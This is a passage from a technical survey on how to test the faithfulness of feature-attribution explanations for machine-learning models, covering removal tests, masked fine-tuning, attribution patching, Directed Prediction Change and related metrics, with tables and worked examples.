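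A real network may fall short of this ideal, so Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separately trained models on three artificial datasets. Each dataset had 11 features, so they could train one model for each of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 subsets of features. They scored the features that four explainers selected, once with EVAL-X and once with the separate models, using AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

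EVAL-X gave a lower AUROC than the separate models in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.001 to 0.027. Jethani and colleagues report that the trend among the explainers stayed the same. The one exception was on the first dataset, where L2X scored slightly higher than another explainer, INVASE, under EVAL-X (0.742 against 0.740) but lower under the separate models (0.759 against 0.767).

On MNIST, they compared each explainer's own predictor with EVAL-X. REAL-X, their proposed explainer, trains its predictor on random selections. BASE-X, a control, uses similar optimisation but trains the two networks together.

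| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same selections |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's pixels are almost useless to a network that hasn't been trained on the code, since guessing among ten digits would give about 10% accuracy. The other figures need more caution. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and if each has an even chance of remaining, nearly every training input keeps between 350 and 434 of them. The evaluator is therefore trained on almost none of the small selections that explainers of this type aim for. The check with 2,048 models can't reveal this weakness, because with 11 features even the smallest subsets appear regularly in training. REAL-X also has an advantage in this comparison, since its predictor is trained with the same objective as EVAL-X.

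### The evaluator is not the deployed model

Hase and colleagues object that EVAL-X scores explanations with a different network from the one that performs the task, so its scores may not reflect faithfulness to the task model. For example, in the ten-column table from the discussion of redundancy, the task model uses only x₁, but EVAL-X can predict the label equally well from x₁ or its copy x₂. An explanation that names x₂ therefore scores as well as the correct one.

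Jethani and colleagues also let the tester use a trained model's outputs as the target instead of the true labels. The evaluator then learns that model's average output over all inputs with the same values for the selected features. This brings the evaluator closer to the task model, because a feature now helps only if the model uses it or if it reveals something about the features the model uses. The problem of the identical columns remains, because x₂ reveals the value of x₁. EVAL-X is better suited to identifying informative features than to identifying the ones a particular model used.

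### Training the task model on ablated inputs

Hase and colleagues propose Counterfactual Training, which needs no second network. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the tokens. Choosing those tokens with a real explainer would make the copies more like the inputs in the later test, but a single explanation can take hundreds or thousands of forward passes, too many to repeat throughout training.

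Counterfactual Training reduced accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Hase and colleagues also removed random tokens from SNLI sentence pairs and compared BERT models trained with and without it, using ten random seeds each. It improved accuracy on the ablated texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between replacement functions. The only significant difference they report was 2.23 points, between hiding tokens from the attention mechanism and replacing them with zero vectors, with 80% of the tokens removed.

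But explanations often scored worse on the newly trained models. The table gives the results for LIME in percentage points, averaged over cuts at 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the tokens. A negative sufficiency means the model was more confident with only the top-ranked tokens than with the full text.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ordinary training | Comprehensiveness, Counterfactual Training | Sufficiency, ordinary training | Sufficiency, Counterfactual Training |
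|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 82.2 | 75.3 | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| BoolQ | 52.0 | 36.3 | 2.2 | −1.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 47.6 | 34.0 | −16.1 | −14.9 |
| FEVER | 33.9 | 22.1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| MultiRC | 39.8 | 28.6 | −5.2 | −5.9 |

Comprehensiveness fell by 7 to 16 points on every dataset, while sufficiency became clearly worse only on SNLI. For integrated gradients, by contrast, sufficiency improved on all five datasets, for example from 43.8 to 32.9 on SNLI.

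Hase and colleagues think the worse scores support their argument about out-of-distribution inputs. When ablated inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find a set of tokens that sends the model's confidence to 0 or 1. Some of the high scores on ordinary models would then come from how those models react to unfamiliar text. They warn against choosing ordinary models on the grounds that they seem easier to explain.

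This reading is plausible, but there is another possible cause. The scores come from different models, and Edin and colleagues showed that the best attainable score varies between models. Counterfactual Training rewards a model for answering correctly when most of the words are missing, which may encourage it to accept any of several words as sufficient evidence. Removing a few top-ranked words would then have less effect, so even a perfect explanation would score lower on comprehensiveness. Comparing raw scores can't distinguish this effect from the one Hase and colleagues describe.

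They also concede that their method can't guarantee that the random seed and the model prior no longer influence the scores. These influences should shrink, though, because the model learns from data how to respond to ablated inputs.

### Masked fine-tuning

Counterfactual Training uses only four levels of removal, but a full removal series includes every level from the intact text to the empty one. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen and colleagues cover the whole range. They start from RoBERTa, which learned to fill in masked tokens during pretraining. That pretraining usually masks no more than about 15% of a text, and ordinary fine-tuning uses no masks, so the model may lose its ability to handle them.

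Their method, masked fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Leave half of the texts in each training batch intact.
2. For each of the other texts, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100%, with every rate equally likely, and mask each token with that probability.
3. Train on the whole batch with the original labels.
4. Check the model after every pass through the training data on two copies of the validation set, one intact and one randomly masked, and keep the version that does best.

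The intact half is meant to preserve performance on ordinary texts, and the masked half trains the model to handle missing tokens. Putting both halves in the same batch avoids the instability that could arise if training alternated between them.

Madsen and colleagues tested the method on 16 classification datasets, with five random seeds and two sizes of RoBERTa (125 and 355 million parameters). The datasets cover inference between sentences (five), question answering (four), paraphrases (two), sentiment (two), medical diagnosis (two) and grammatical acceptability (one). Their training sets range from 200 to about 549,000 examples.

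On intact texts, models performed as well after masked fine-tuning as after ordinary fine-tuning, and slightly better on some tasks. Madsen and colleagues suggest that the masks act as regularisation, which helps a model generalise. Masked fine-tuning needed roughly twice as many passes through the data. Masking every training text, instead of leaving half of them intact, reduced performance on intact texts and often made training unstable.

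With the larger model, up to three of five masked fine-tuning runs also failed to converge properly on each of two artificial question-answering datasets, bAbI-2 and bAbI-3. The averages over all datasets leave out failed runs, so the finding that masked fine-tuning does not reduce performance applies only to successful ones. Madsen and colleagues expect that better training settings would prevent most failures.

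### Checking that masked texts are familiar to the model

One way to check whether a model handles masks properly is to mask the whole text. Only the text's length remains, so the model should do about as well as always guessing the most common class, which would give an accuracy of 62% on the question-answering dataset BoolQ. Models with ordinary fine-tuning scored below this level, while models with masked fine-tuning reached it.

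No such reference value exists for partly masked texts. Masking tokens according to an explanation may also produce texts that differ from the randomly masked ones in training. Madsen and colleagues therefore use MaSF, a statistical test that Matan and colleagues developed for image networks. It checks whether the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute, look normal when the input is masked text.

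1. Run the model on randomly masked validation texts. For every activation, record the highest value it reaches at any token in each text. These values show the normal range.
2. Do the same for a text masked according to an explanation. For each activation, find the share of validation texts with a lower value and the share with a higher one, and take the smaller share as the p-value. A very small p-value means an unusual activation.
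3. Combine the N p-values in each layer with Simes's method, which sorts them from smallest to largest, multiplies the i-th by N/i and takes the smallest result.
4. Convert each layer's result into a new p-value by comparing it with the validation texts. Combine the layers with Fisher's method, which adds up −2 log p, and compare this sum with the validation texts as well. The outcome is one p-value for the text.
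5. Use Simes's method again to combine the p-values of all the test texts.

For a layer with three activations and p-values of 0.01, 0.20 and 0.60, step 3 gives 0.03, 0.30 and 0.60, so the result is 0.03. The multiplication prevents false alarms, because a few activations among thousands will look extreme by chance. If the final p-value is below 0.05, the tester concludes that at least some of the masked texts are out of distribution.

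Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately for each explainer. Only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently. On a few datasets, including bAbI-2, even these models failed when every token was masked. Madsen and colleagues attribute these failures to the test, because the masking rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and hardly any validation texts are fully masked. The models performed as well as expected on fully masked texts, which supports this explanation.

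Passing the MaSF test doesn't prove that the masked texts are in-distribution, because the test may miss a difference. A model can also make a poor prediction when its activations look normal, so Madsen and colleagues consider the test together with the models' performance.

### Recursive removal with a fixed model

With a model that handles masks, a tester can follow the Recursive ROAR procedure without retraining. The tester still masks 10% of the tokens at a time and recomputes the explanation after each step, but every prediction comes from the same model.

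Keeping the model fixed also removes a source of label leakage, because a model trained only with random masks has had no chance to learn to predict the label from a mask's position.

Madsen and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones from Recursive ROAR, both on RoBERTa-base. They use RACU, the relative area between the random curve and the explainer's curve. Each cell gives the RACU in per cent with masked fine-tuning, then with Recursive ROAR.

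| Dataset | Gradients | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 40.4 / 26.1 | 23.5 / 18.6 | 45.3 / 32.9 |
| IMDB | 47.8 / 25.4 | 24.7 / 16.9 | 35.4 / 35.1 |
| SNLI | 62.2 / 50.7 | 44.8 / 41.0 | 62.3 / 56.7 |
| Diabetes | 91.8 / 57.9 | 87.9 / 53.4 | 90.5 / 26.1 |
| bAbI-3 | 97.3 / 34.0 | 101.2 / 22.4 | 100.9 / −27.9 |

RACU scores are higher with masked fine-tuning than with Recursive ROAR in all 24 comparisons, which cover eight datasets and three explainers, though the difference is sometimes tiny. The difference is largest for integrated gradients on bAbI-3. This explainer did worse than random removal in Recursive ROAR, but with masked fine-tuning it scored about the normal maximum for RACU.

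Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect. Recursive ROAR leaks the label, and the two methods score different models, even though both start from RoBERTa-base. Retrained models can also learn from whatever information an explainer leaves behind, which would lower the RACU of an equally good explanation.

Masked fine-tuning may therefore make explanations more faithful, or it may only give them higher scores. Finding out would require measuring faithfulness on the same architecture with ordinary fine-tuning. Madsen and colleagues did not do this because they consider the removal test invalid for a model when masked inputs are out of distribution.

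The results also depend on whether the tester uses the signs of the scores. On SST-2, leave-one-out has a RACU of 54.9% if tokens are ranked by the size of their scores, and 171.3% if negative scores go to the bottom of the ranking. Values above 100% are possible because RACU treats performance on a fully masked text as the lowest an explainer can reach. If a tester masks only the words that support the correct class, the remaining words can push the model towards the wrong class, so that it performs worse than with no words at all. Madsen and colleagues leave it to the reader to decide whether comparing signed and unsigned explainers is fair.

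The paper concludes that explainers based on masking are consistently the most faithful on these models. With signed scores, leave-one-out beat integrated gradients on 15 of the 16 datasets with RoBERTa-base. But the advantage is less consistent with unsigned scores, where plain gradients scored higher than leave-one-out on IMDB (47.8% to 39.8%) and on the hospital records in Anemia (62.1% to 49.2%). Leave-one-out may also benefit from using the same mask token as the test.

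A more basic doubt is that nothing in the training requires the model to use the same features for the masked and unmasked halves of each batch. It could learn to rely on "superb" in a full review but switch to "wonderful" whenever it sees a mask. Madsen and colleagues compare their method to training one network on two tasks. Sharing one set of weights between the tasks may make such switching less likely, but neither MaSF nor the accuracy checks would detect it.

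### Fine-tuning with random masks for images and time series

*F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the model with random masks before the removal test, and its experiments cover images and time series as well as text.

*F-Fidelity* tests whether its metric can recover a known ranking of explainers. It starts with one explainer and creates progressively worse versions by making larger controlled random changes to its output. Larger changes should make the output less faithful, so a good metric should rank the versions in that order. The paper reports that its metric matched the known order better than existing methods did.

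The design resembles Chan and colleagues' comparison of real explanations with random scores, but it tests finer differences. It still assumes that the original explanation is reasonably faithful, because random changes to a poor explanation may not make it worse. Recognising damaged versions of one explainer may also be easier than ranking two explainers that make different kinds of mistakes.

The same work argues, with a theoretical analysis and experiments, that a tester can use the metric to estimate how many features the true explanation contains. This result holds only if the explainer is faithful, so a tester can't rely on the estimate before establishing that.

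### What training once saves

For a given dataset and architecture, masked fine-tuning needs five training runs, one per seed, however many explainers are tested, while Recursive ROAR needs about 50 for each explainer. Masked fine-tuning also doesn't require explanations of the training texts. On SST-2, the tester therefore explains only the 872 test sentences, rather than those plus about 54,000 training sentences.

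The other repeated work is still needed. Madsen and colleagues report the following times, in hours and minutes, for one seed of RoBERTa-base on a single V100 GPU.

| Work | SST-2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Masked fine-tuning | 1:19 | 1:44 |
| MaSF check, without computing explanations | 0:09 | 0:15 |
| Running the model on the masked texts | 0:01 | 0:13 |
| Computing gradients | 0:02 | 0:34 |
| Computing integrated gradients | 0:04 | 6:49 |
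| Computing leave-one-out | 0:09 | 25:02 |

On the short sentences of SST-2, training takes most of the time. On IMDB, which has 25,000 long test reviews, leave-one-out takes about 14 times as long as training, while the ablated test runs take only 13 minutes. Recomputing the explanations is part of the reason. For a 20-word sentence, leave-one-out masks 20 words in turn for the first explanation, 18 for the second, and so on down to two, for a total of 110 forward passes, not counting the predictions on the masked sentences.

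Redundant words still make recomputing necessary for most explainers, but not for beam search, which chooses each word in light of those already masked.

The model's builder must decide in advance to use masked fine-tuning. If a company has already deployed a model with ordinary fine-tuning, a tester can apply masked fine-tuning to a copy, but the scores describe only the copy unless the company deploys it in place of the original. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this as a significant limitation. Their results also cover only masked language models, not the generative models that now dominate.

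## Can a faithfulness score be computed with fewer ablated inputs?

Even a model trained to handle missing features has to run on every ablated input in a removal series. The exception is an additive model, in which each feature adds a fixed amount to the output for the empty input, regardless of which other features are present. A tester who knows these amounts can calculate the scores without running the model on each ablated input.

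Let c(1), …, c(L) be the contributions, listed in the order in which an explanation removes the features. The contribution c(1) is missing from all the ablated inputs R₁ to R_L, c(2) from all but the first, and c(L) only from the last. Adding up what is missing at each step gives

comprehensiveness = Σᵢ (L − i + 1) c(i) / (L + 1)

When the tester adds features back in the same order, c(i) is missing from the first i inputs, K₀ to Kᵢ₋₁, so

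sufficiency = Σᵢ i · c(i) / (L + 1)

The words "superb", "warm" and "the" contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so comprehensiveness is (3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.275 and sufficiency is (1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0)/4 = 0.125. The step-by-step calculation gave the same values.

Each feature's weights in the two formulas add up to L + 1, so the two scores add up to the sum of the contributions, which is the full prediction minus the empty-input prediction (0.4 in the example). This total is the same for every ranking, so a ranking with higher comprehensiveness has lower sufficiency by the same amount, and both metrics put explanations in the same order. The best ranking sorts the features from largest to smallest contribution. If a smaller contribution comes directly before a larger one, swapping them raises comprehensiveness by their difference divided by L + 1, and repeated swaps lead to the sorted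 order.

For a linear model, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the replacement value. Many simple classifiers are additive only in their raw score, which another function converts into a probability, so the formulas hold for the raw score but not for the probability. The tester can still compute the probability at each step without running the model again, by subtracting the contributions from the raw score and applying that function. Sorting the features by contribution, largest first, is still the best choice because it makes the remaining raw score as low as possible at every step.

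A tester who knows that a model is additive but can't see its weights needs L + 1 forward passes, one for the intact input and one for each single removal. These passes are enough to score any number of explanations.

Assuming additivity without checking it can cause large errors. In the example where a or b alone is enough to add 0.40 and c adds 0.05, the single removals lower the prediction by 0, 0 and 0.05. The formula then gives the ranking a, b, c a comprehensiveness of 0.0125 instead of the correct 0.2125. Running both full series can reveal the problem. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to 0.35 for this ranking, but if the effects were additive, they would add up to 0.45, the total fall in the prediction. A matching total would not prove additivity, since interactions can cancel out.

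### Why no exact shortcut works for every model

Suppose a tester has run a model f on some inputs, but the score also depends on an ablated input R that wasn't among them. Suppose a second model gives the same output as f on every input except R, where its output is higher by δ. The two models have the same outputs on every input the tester ran, so any calculation from those runs gives them the same score. Their true comprehensiveness differs by δ/(L + 1), so the calculation is wrong for at least one of them. Choosing each input based on earlier results doesn't help, because identical results lead to the same choices.

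The possible error grows with the number of skipped inputs. Suppose a tester runs a model on a 20-word sentence, the empty text and 10 of the 19 inputs in between. If outputs can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, two models that agree on all those runs can differ in comprehensiveness by as much as 9/21, or 0.43. The gap between LIME and gradients in Zhou and Shah's film-review data was smaller than this possible error.

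Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, so a tester can often use fewer forward passes than this worst case requires. But computing the exact score with fewer passes requires knowing something about the model's structure. For example, if a model is a sum of four functions that each depend on a separate group of five words, 125 forward passes determine its output on all 2²⁰ ablated versions of a 20-word sentence. Without such knowledge, the tester has to accept an approximation or a random sample.

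### Estimating removals from gradients

A gradient can estimate the effect of every single removal at once. If bᵢ is the value that replaces xᵢ, the first-order estimate is

f(x) − f(x without xᵢ) ≈ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

One forward and one backward pass give the slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ for all L features. For text, xᵢ is the list of numbers that represents a word, so the estimate works when the word is replaced with a mask token or a zero vector, but not when it is deleted, because deletion leaves no replacement value.

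Substituting these estimates for the contributions in the additive formula approximates the comprehensiveness of any ranking without ablated runs. However, the ranking that sorts the features by these same estimates always gets the best score. With a replacement value of zero, that is the ranking produced by input × gradient. The approximation therefore can't show whether another explainer is better.

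The estimate also fails when the output is flat around the input, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) calls saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the estimated effect of replacing x with 0 is also zero, but the replacement actually lowers the output from 1 to 0.

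Confident classifiers have the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a model turns a raw score of 5 into a probability of 0.993 with the usual logistic function, and removing one word lowers the raw score to 0. The probability falls by 0.493, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only 0.033.

Gradient estimates avoid running the model on strange inputs, so they don't measure how it behaves on them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness: attribution scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must be valid for the model. For masking, the second condition means that the model saw masked contexts in training. Gradient methods fail the first condition because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't match the effect of a full removal. Removal methods fail the second if the replacement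 is out-of-distribution.

### Corrections from work on internal components

The most detailed studies of this approximation concern the internal parts of language models. In activation patching, a researcher replaces the output of one component, such as a neuron, with its value on a contrasting prompt and measures how the prediction changes. Testing each component takes a separate forward pass. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron outputs to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching replaces these runs with the first-order estimate, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total for all components.

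Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why it misses important components. One is that attention weights can saturate, meaning they are so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanishes. As *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) explains, a small attention weight α becomes large only after the underlying score changes by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. Kramár and colleagues therefore recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This adds less computation than two forward passes.

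The other reason is that a component's direct and indirect effects can nearly cancel. For example, a component may raise the prediction directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.95 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.05. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 5% too large, the estimated total is 0.0025, a twentieth of the true effect. To disrupt the cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. They then verify the highest-ranked components with real activation patching, and patch random groups of the rest to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

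Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the change in a component's activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the error of the first-order estimate is

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

They calculate the first term with an additional backward pass. When the change is too large for one correction, they divide it into smaller steps and correct each one. In the logistic example, the second-order estimate of the fall is 0.115, still far below the true value of 0.493. Using five steps gives 0.489. A single correction doesn't improve the estimate for Sundararajan and colleagues' flat function, because its second derivative at x = 2 is also zero.

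The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the fact task, it completes a factual statement.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
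| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Corrections reduce the error a lot on some tasks and very little on others, and a single correction more than doubled it for Pythia. The paper's text reports that one correction reduces the error by 72 to 90% for attention heads, but its table shows a reduction above 62% for only one of the 14 model and task combinations.

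Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate to flag unreliable estimates. On Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of all components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. On GPT-2, correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every component, with 28% of the computation.

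The correction is hardly worth using for a removal test, though, because it requires at least one more backward pass for each feature. Removing the feature and running the model again takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer.

A better use of exact runs is to correct the estimates for features that the tester has not removed. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this for internal components. On each prompt, they measure a small sample of components, spread evenly from low to high estimates. They then take the median error (exact value minus estimate) and add it to every unmeasured estimate. They use the remaining exact runs to measure the components with the largest estimates.

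With 256 exact measurements per layer, this method reduced the average error on Gemma 2 9B by 17 to 26%, compared with using the same running time only for the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the largest estimates instead, the error increased in eight of nine settings.

They also learned each component's average error from earlier prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of dataset averages by 75 to 79% without any exact measurements on the new prompts. On the name task, it increased the error for Qwen 2.5 by 52%. Where it helped, they estimate that the computation saved would equal the computation used for the initial measurements after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

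All these methods estimate the effect of changing one component alone, but comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing several features together. Zhang and Wang note that joint changes add a term for every pair of components. Measuring these terms for n components would take on the order of n² second-derivative calculations. In the example with a and b, even perfect estimates of the single removals would miss most of the fall from removing both.

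### Fewer removal levels

A tester can also run only part of the removal series. Testing a 100-word text after every tenth removal takes 10 ablated runs instead of 100. If the prediction never rises as words are removed, each skipped value lies between its tested neighbours. Comprehensiveness then lies within a range no wider than 9/101 of the total fall in the prediction, or about 0.036 for a fall of 0.4.

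Two explanations can have full scores that differ by that entire range and still get the same coarse score. Suppose removing words in the order one explanation ranks them lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.5 at the first word, while using the other explanation's order does so only at the tenth. Their full scores are 0.396 and 0.360, but the average over every tenth level is 0.364 for both. Placing more of the cuts near the top of the ranking, as DeYoung and colleagues did, reduces this problem for good explanations, because most of the drop in prediction occurs there. If the prediction can rise and fall between cuts, the bound no longer holds.

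Choosing the level at random avoids systematic error in a dataset average. If every level from 0 to L is equally likely, the expected fall at the chosen level equals the comprehensiveness. Suppose true scores vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the falls within each text's series also have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the tester is limited to about 10,000 forward passes. Testing 100 texts at every level gives a standard error of 0.02. Testing 5,000 texts, each intact and at one random level, gives a standard error of 0.004.

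This saving can disappear once the tester counts the passes needed to produce the explanations. With LIME at 5,000 passes per explanation, explaining 5,000 texts takes 25 million passes, while explaining 100 texts takes 500,000. Random levels make sense when explanations take little computation, as with gradients. Even then, they provide only an average, because a single random level is weak evidence about any one explanation.

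### Fewer test examples

Testing fewer inputs means computing fewer explanations as well as fewer ablated runs. The error of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. When comparing explainers, a tester should use the same inputs for all of them, so that differences between easy and hard inputs largely cancel out.

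*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tests explanations on 30 sales series drawn at random from 174,685. The gap in the deletion test ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 over five choices of background data, with p-values between 0.00003 and 0.00011. The paper argues that such a clear result from only 30 series is strong evidence about the method across the whole set.

That is reasonable evidence that the average gap is above zero, but the size of the gap is much less certain. If the p-values come from an ordinary t-test, the 95% margin of error is nearly half the gap. The range over five choices of background data doesn't include this uncertainty, which comes from the choice of series. Thirty series would rarely be enough to separate two explainers with similar scores, and an average can't establish that the explanation of a particular series is faithful.

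### Predicting attributions with a trained network

Amortised attribution trains a second network to predict an explainer's scores directly from the input. Once trained, the network produces an explanation in one pass. But training it requires many examples of correct scores, which the tester wanted to avoid computing.

*Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that rough scores can be enough to train a network. In the example with a and b, a single random order credits a with either 0.40 or 0. These values average to its Shapley value of 0.20, and a network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average.

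This works only if the rough scores are unbiased (correct on average). Covert and colleagues prove that random noise slows training but doesn't change what the network ideally learns, while systematic error makes it learn the wrong function. They report that the method is often about ten times faster than computing the scores separately for each input, especially on large datasets.

Amortisation speeds up the explainer but doesn't reduce the number of runs needed for the test. Measuring the comprehensiveness of a predicted explanation for a 20-word sentence still takes 20 ablated runs. If an explanation takes 5,000 forward passes and amortisation reduces this to the equivalent of 500, the total for explaining and testing a sentence falls from 5,020 to 520. For gradients, amortisation would save almost nothing.

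The predicted scores also need a separate test, because they only approximate the original explainer's. A tester could train a network to predict the model's outputs on ablated inputs, but the faithfulness score would then depend on how well that network imitates the model on inputs nobody has checked.

### Directed Prediction Change

Infidelity takes many forward passes because it averages over random changes to the input. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, propose a metric without random changes. They start from Prediction Change, which replaces features in the order of their scores and records

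PCₜ = prediction after step t − prediction before step t

The tester runs the series twice, once from the highest-ranked feature to the lowest and once in reverse. The score is the area between the two curves, with more weight on the early steps. A higher score is better.

Prediction Change suits explainers such as integrated gradients, which measure how a feature's difference from a baseline affects the prediction, but not local explainers such as plain gradients, which describe what happens if a feature increases slightly. For example, the model f = 0.5 + 0.1x has a gradient of 0.1, which correctly shows that increasing x raises the prediction. If the input is x = −2 and the baseline is 0, replacing the input with the baseline increases x, so the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.5. This counts as a mistake under Prediction Change, because removing a feature with a positive score is supposed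 to lower the prediction.

Directed Prediction Change, or DPC, corrects for the direction:

DPCₜ = sign(eᵢ) × sign(xᵢ − bᵢ) × PCₜ

Here i is the feature replaced at step t, eᵢ is its attribution score and bᵢ is its baseline value. The paper uses signs inconsistently, so this version measures the change as the original value minus the new one, as the paper's infidelity formula does. In the example, the signs are positive and negative, so a rise of 0.2 becomes −0.2 and counts in the gradient's favour. When a step replaces a group of pixels, the tester sums their scores and their changes before taking the signs.

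DPC gives the same result every time because the explanation sets the order of the features and the baseline sets their replacements. It has no sampling error, but it can still be systematically wrong.

Iselborn and colleagues tested seven explainers on credit records with 20 features and on photographs of skin lesions, using a linear model and a neural network for each dataset. For the linear models, the gradient is the correct local explanation. On these models, it scored about as low as random attributions under Prediction Change, but clearly above the other explainers under DPC.

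DPC used 20 steps in each direction, or 40 model runs per explanation, compared with 640 for infidelity on the photographs. With the image network on an A100 GPU, the median running time was 577 seconds for DPC and 5,714 for infidelity, a speed-up of 9.91. The mean speed-up was 8.30. These figures depend on the choice of 640 samples, which Iselborn and colleagues justify by showing that smaller samples made it hard to distinguish explainers. A tester can compute both Prediction Change and DPC from the same runs, but infidelity needs separate samples for the two kinds of explainer, so the combined speed-up is about 20.

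The 4,744 "distinct explanations" in the abstract are combinations of a model, an explainer and its settings, each evaluated on many inputs. About 95% use a version of LIME, so Iselborn and colleagues analyse LIME separately.

They claim that DPC measures the same property as infidelity computed with small random changes to the input. If so, the rank correlation between the two should be close to −1, because low infidelity and high DPC both indicate a more faithful attribution.

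| Model | Other explainers | LIME only |
|---|---|---|
| Credit records, linear | −0.71 | −0.83 |
| Credit records, neural network | −0.42 | 0.70 |
| Skin photographs, linear | −0.57 | −0.07 |
| Skin photographs, neural network | −0.42 | −0.64 |

Most of the correlations have the expected sign, but for LIME on the credit network the two metrics give largely opposite rankings. Iselborn and colleagues point out that infidelity hardly varied between many LIME settings. They also found that it gave the worst ratings to settings that assigned almost no importance to any feature, while DPC rated some misleading explanations lower than these. They consider DPC's ranking more sensible because users can easily recognise an empty explanation. That may be a reason to prefer DPC, but it doesn't show that the two metrics measure the same thing.

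Their other evidence, the small number of LIME settings that no other setting beats on both metrics, doesn't indicate that the metrics agree. There were 9 and 21 such settings out of 729 for the credit models, and 11 and 13 out of 1,536 for the image models. Two unrelated metrics would produce about 7 out of 729 and 8 out of 1,536 on average.

The definitions also differ in that DPC uses only the order and signs of the scores, while infidelity tests their size too. DPC also replaces whole features with a baseline, which can be a large change. For f = (x − 1)², with an input of 2 and a baseline of −1, the gradient is positive because the output rises as x increases slightly. But replacing the input with the baseline also raises the output, from 1 to 4, so DPC counts against the gradient even though it is a correct local explanation.

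DPC is therefore a useful, repeatable test of whether the signs and order of local attributions fit larger changes in the input, but the evidence doesn't support using it as a direct substitute for infidelity. Iselborn and colleagues found it less accurate on images, possibly because opposing changes cancel within a group of pixels or because the altered images are out of distribution. They suggest using smaller, local changes in future work.

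### Checking that the attributions add up

The check with the fewest forward passes compares the sum of the attribution scores with the change in the prediction:

Σᵢ eᵢ = f(x) − f(baseline)

This property is called completeness. Checking it takes two forward passes, and DFKI groups it with infidelity and sensitivity-n. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a sanity check, useful when the size of the prediction matters, as in setting insurance premiums.

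Passing this test doesn't establish faithfulness, because the test only checks the sum of the L scores. For a 20-word sentence, 19 scores can be arbitrary if the last one makes up the difference. In the three-word example, an explanation that assigns 0 to "superb" and "warm" and 0.4 to "the" passes, although "the" has no effect on the prediction.

Some explainers are guaranteed to pass this check if they are calculated correctly. Sarpong and Commey point out that the completeness of integrated gradients is a theorem about the method rather than a finding about a particular model or dataset. For these explainers, the check can only detect calculation errors, such as using too few steps along the path. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and the Shapley calculation divide the output differently, but both pass, so the check can't show which is better.

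Failing doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong either. In that example, leave-one-out gives each variable a score of 1, so the scores sum to 2, twice the change in the output. Yet each score is exactly the effect of removing that variable, which is all leave-one-out is meant to measure.

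## Can one search directly for the explanation that scores best?

Comprehensiveness depends only on the model, the input and the explanation's ranking of the features. Anyone who can run the model can therefore score any ranking and search for the best one, instead of accepting whatever LIME or SHAP produces. Zhou and Shah call a metric with this property solvable. They ask why people who trust such a metric still use explainers designed for something else.

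In their definition, an explanation e* solves a metric m for an input x if

m(x, e*) ≥ m(x, e) for every possible list of scores e

The sign is reversed for metrics such as sufficiency, where lower is better. The definition excludes tests in which researchers plant a false clue in the training data and check whether an explainer finds it, because the researchers use knowledge that the explainer doesn't have. It also excludes ROAR, because its score comes from new models trained on a whole dataset.

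### Metrics that leave-one-out already solves

Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out achieves the best possible score on two of the standard metrics. The first is deletion rank correlation, on which it automatically scores perfectly. The second is the share of decisions that change when the top-ranked feature is removed. Leave-one-out gives the top rank to the feature whose removal lowers the prediction most, so if removing any one feature can change the decision, removing this one will.

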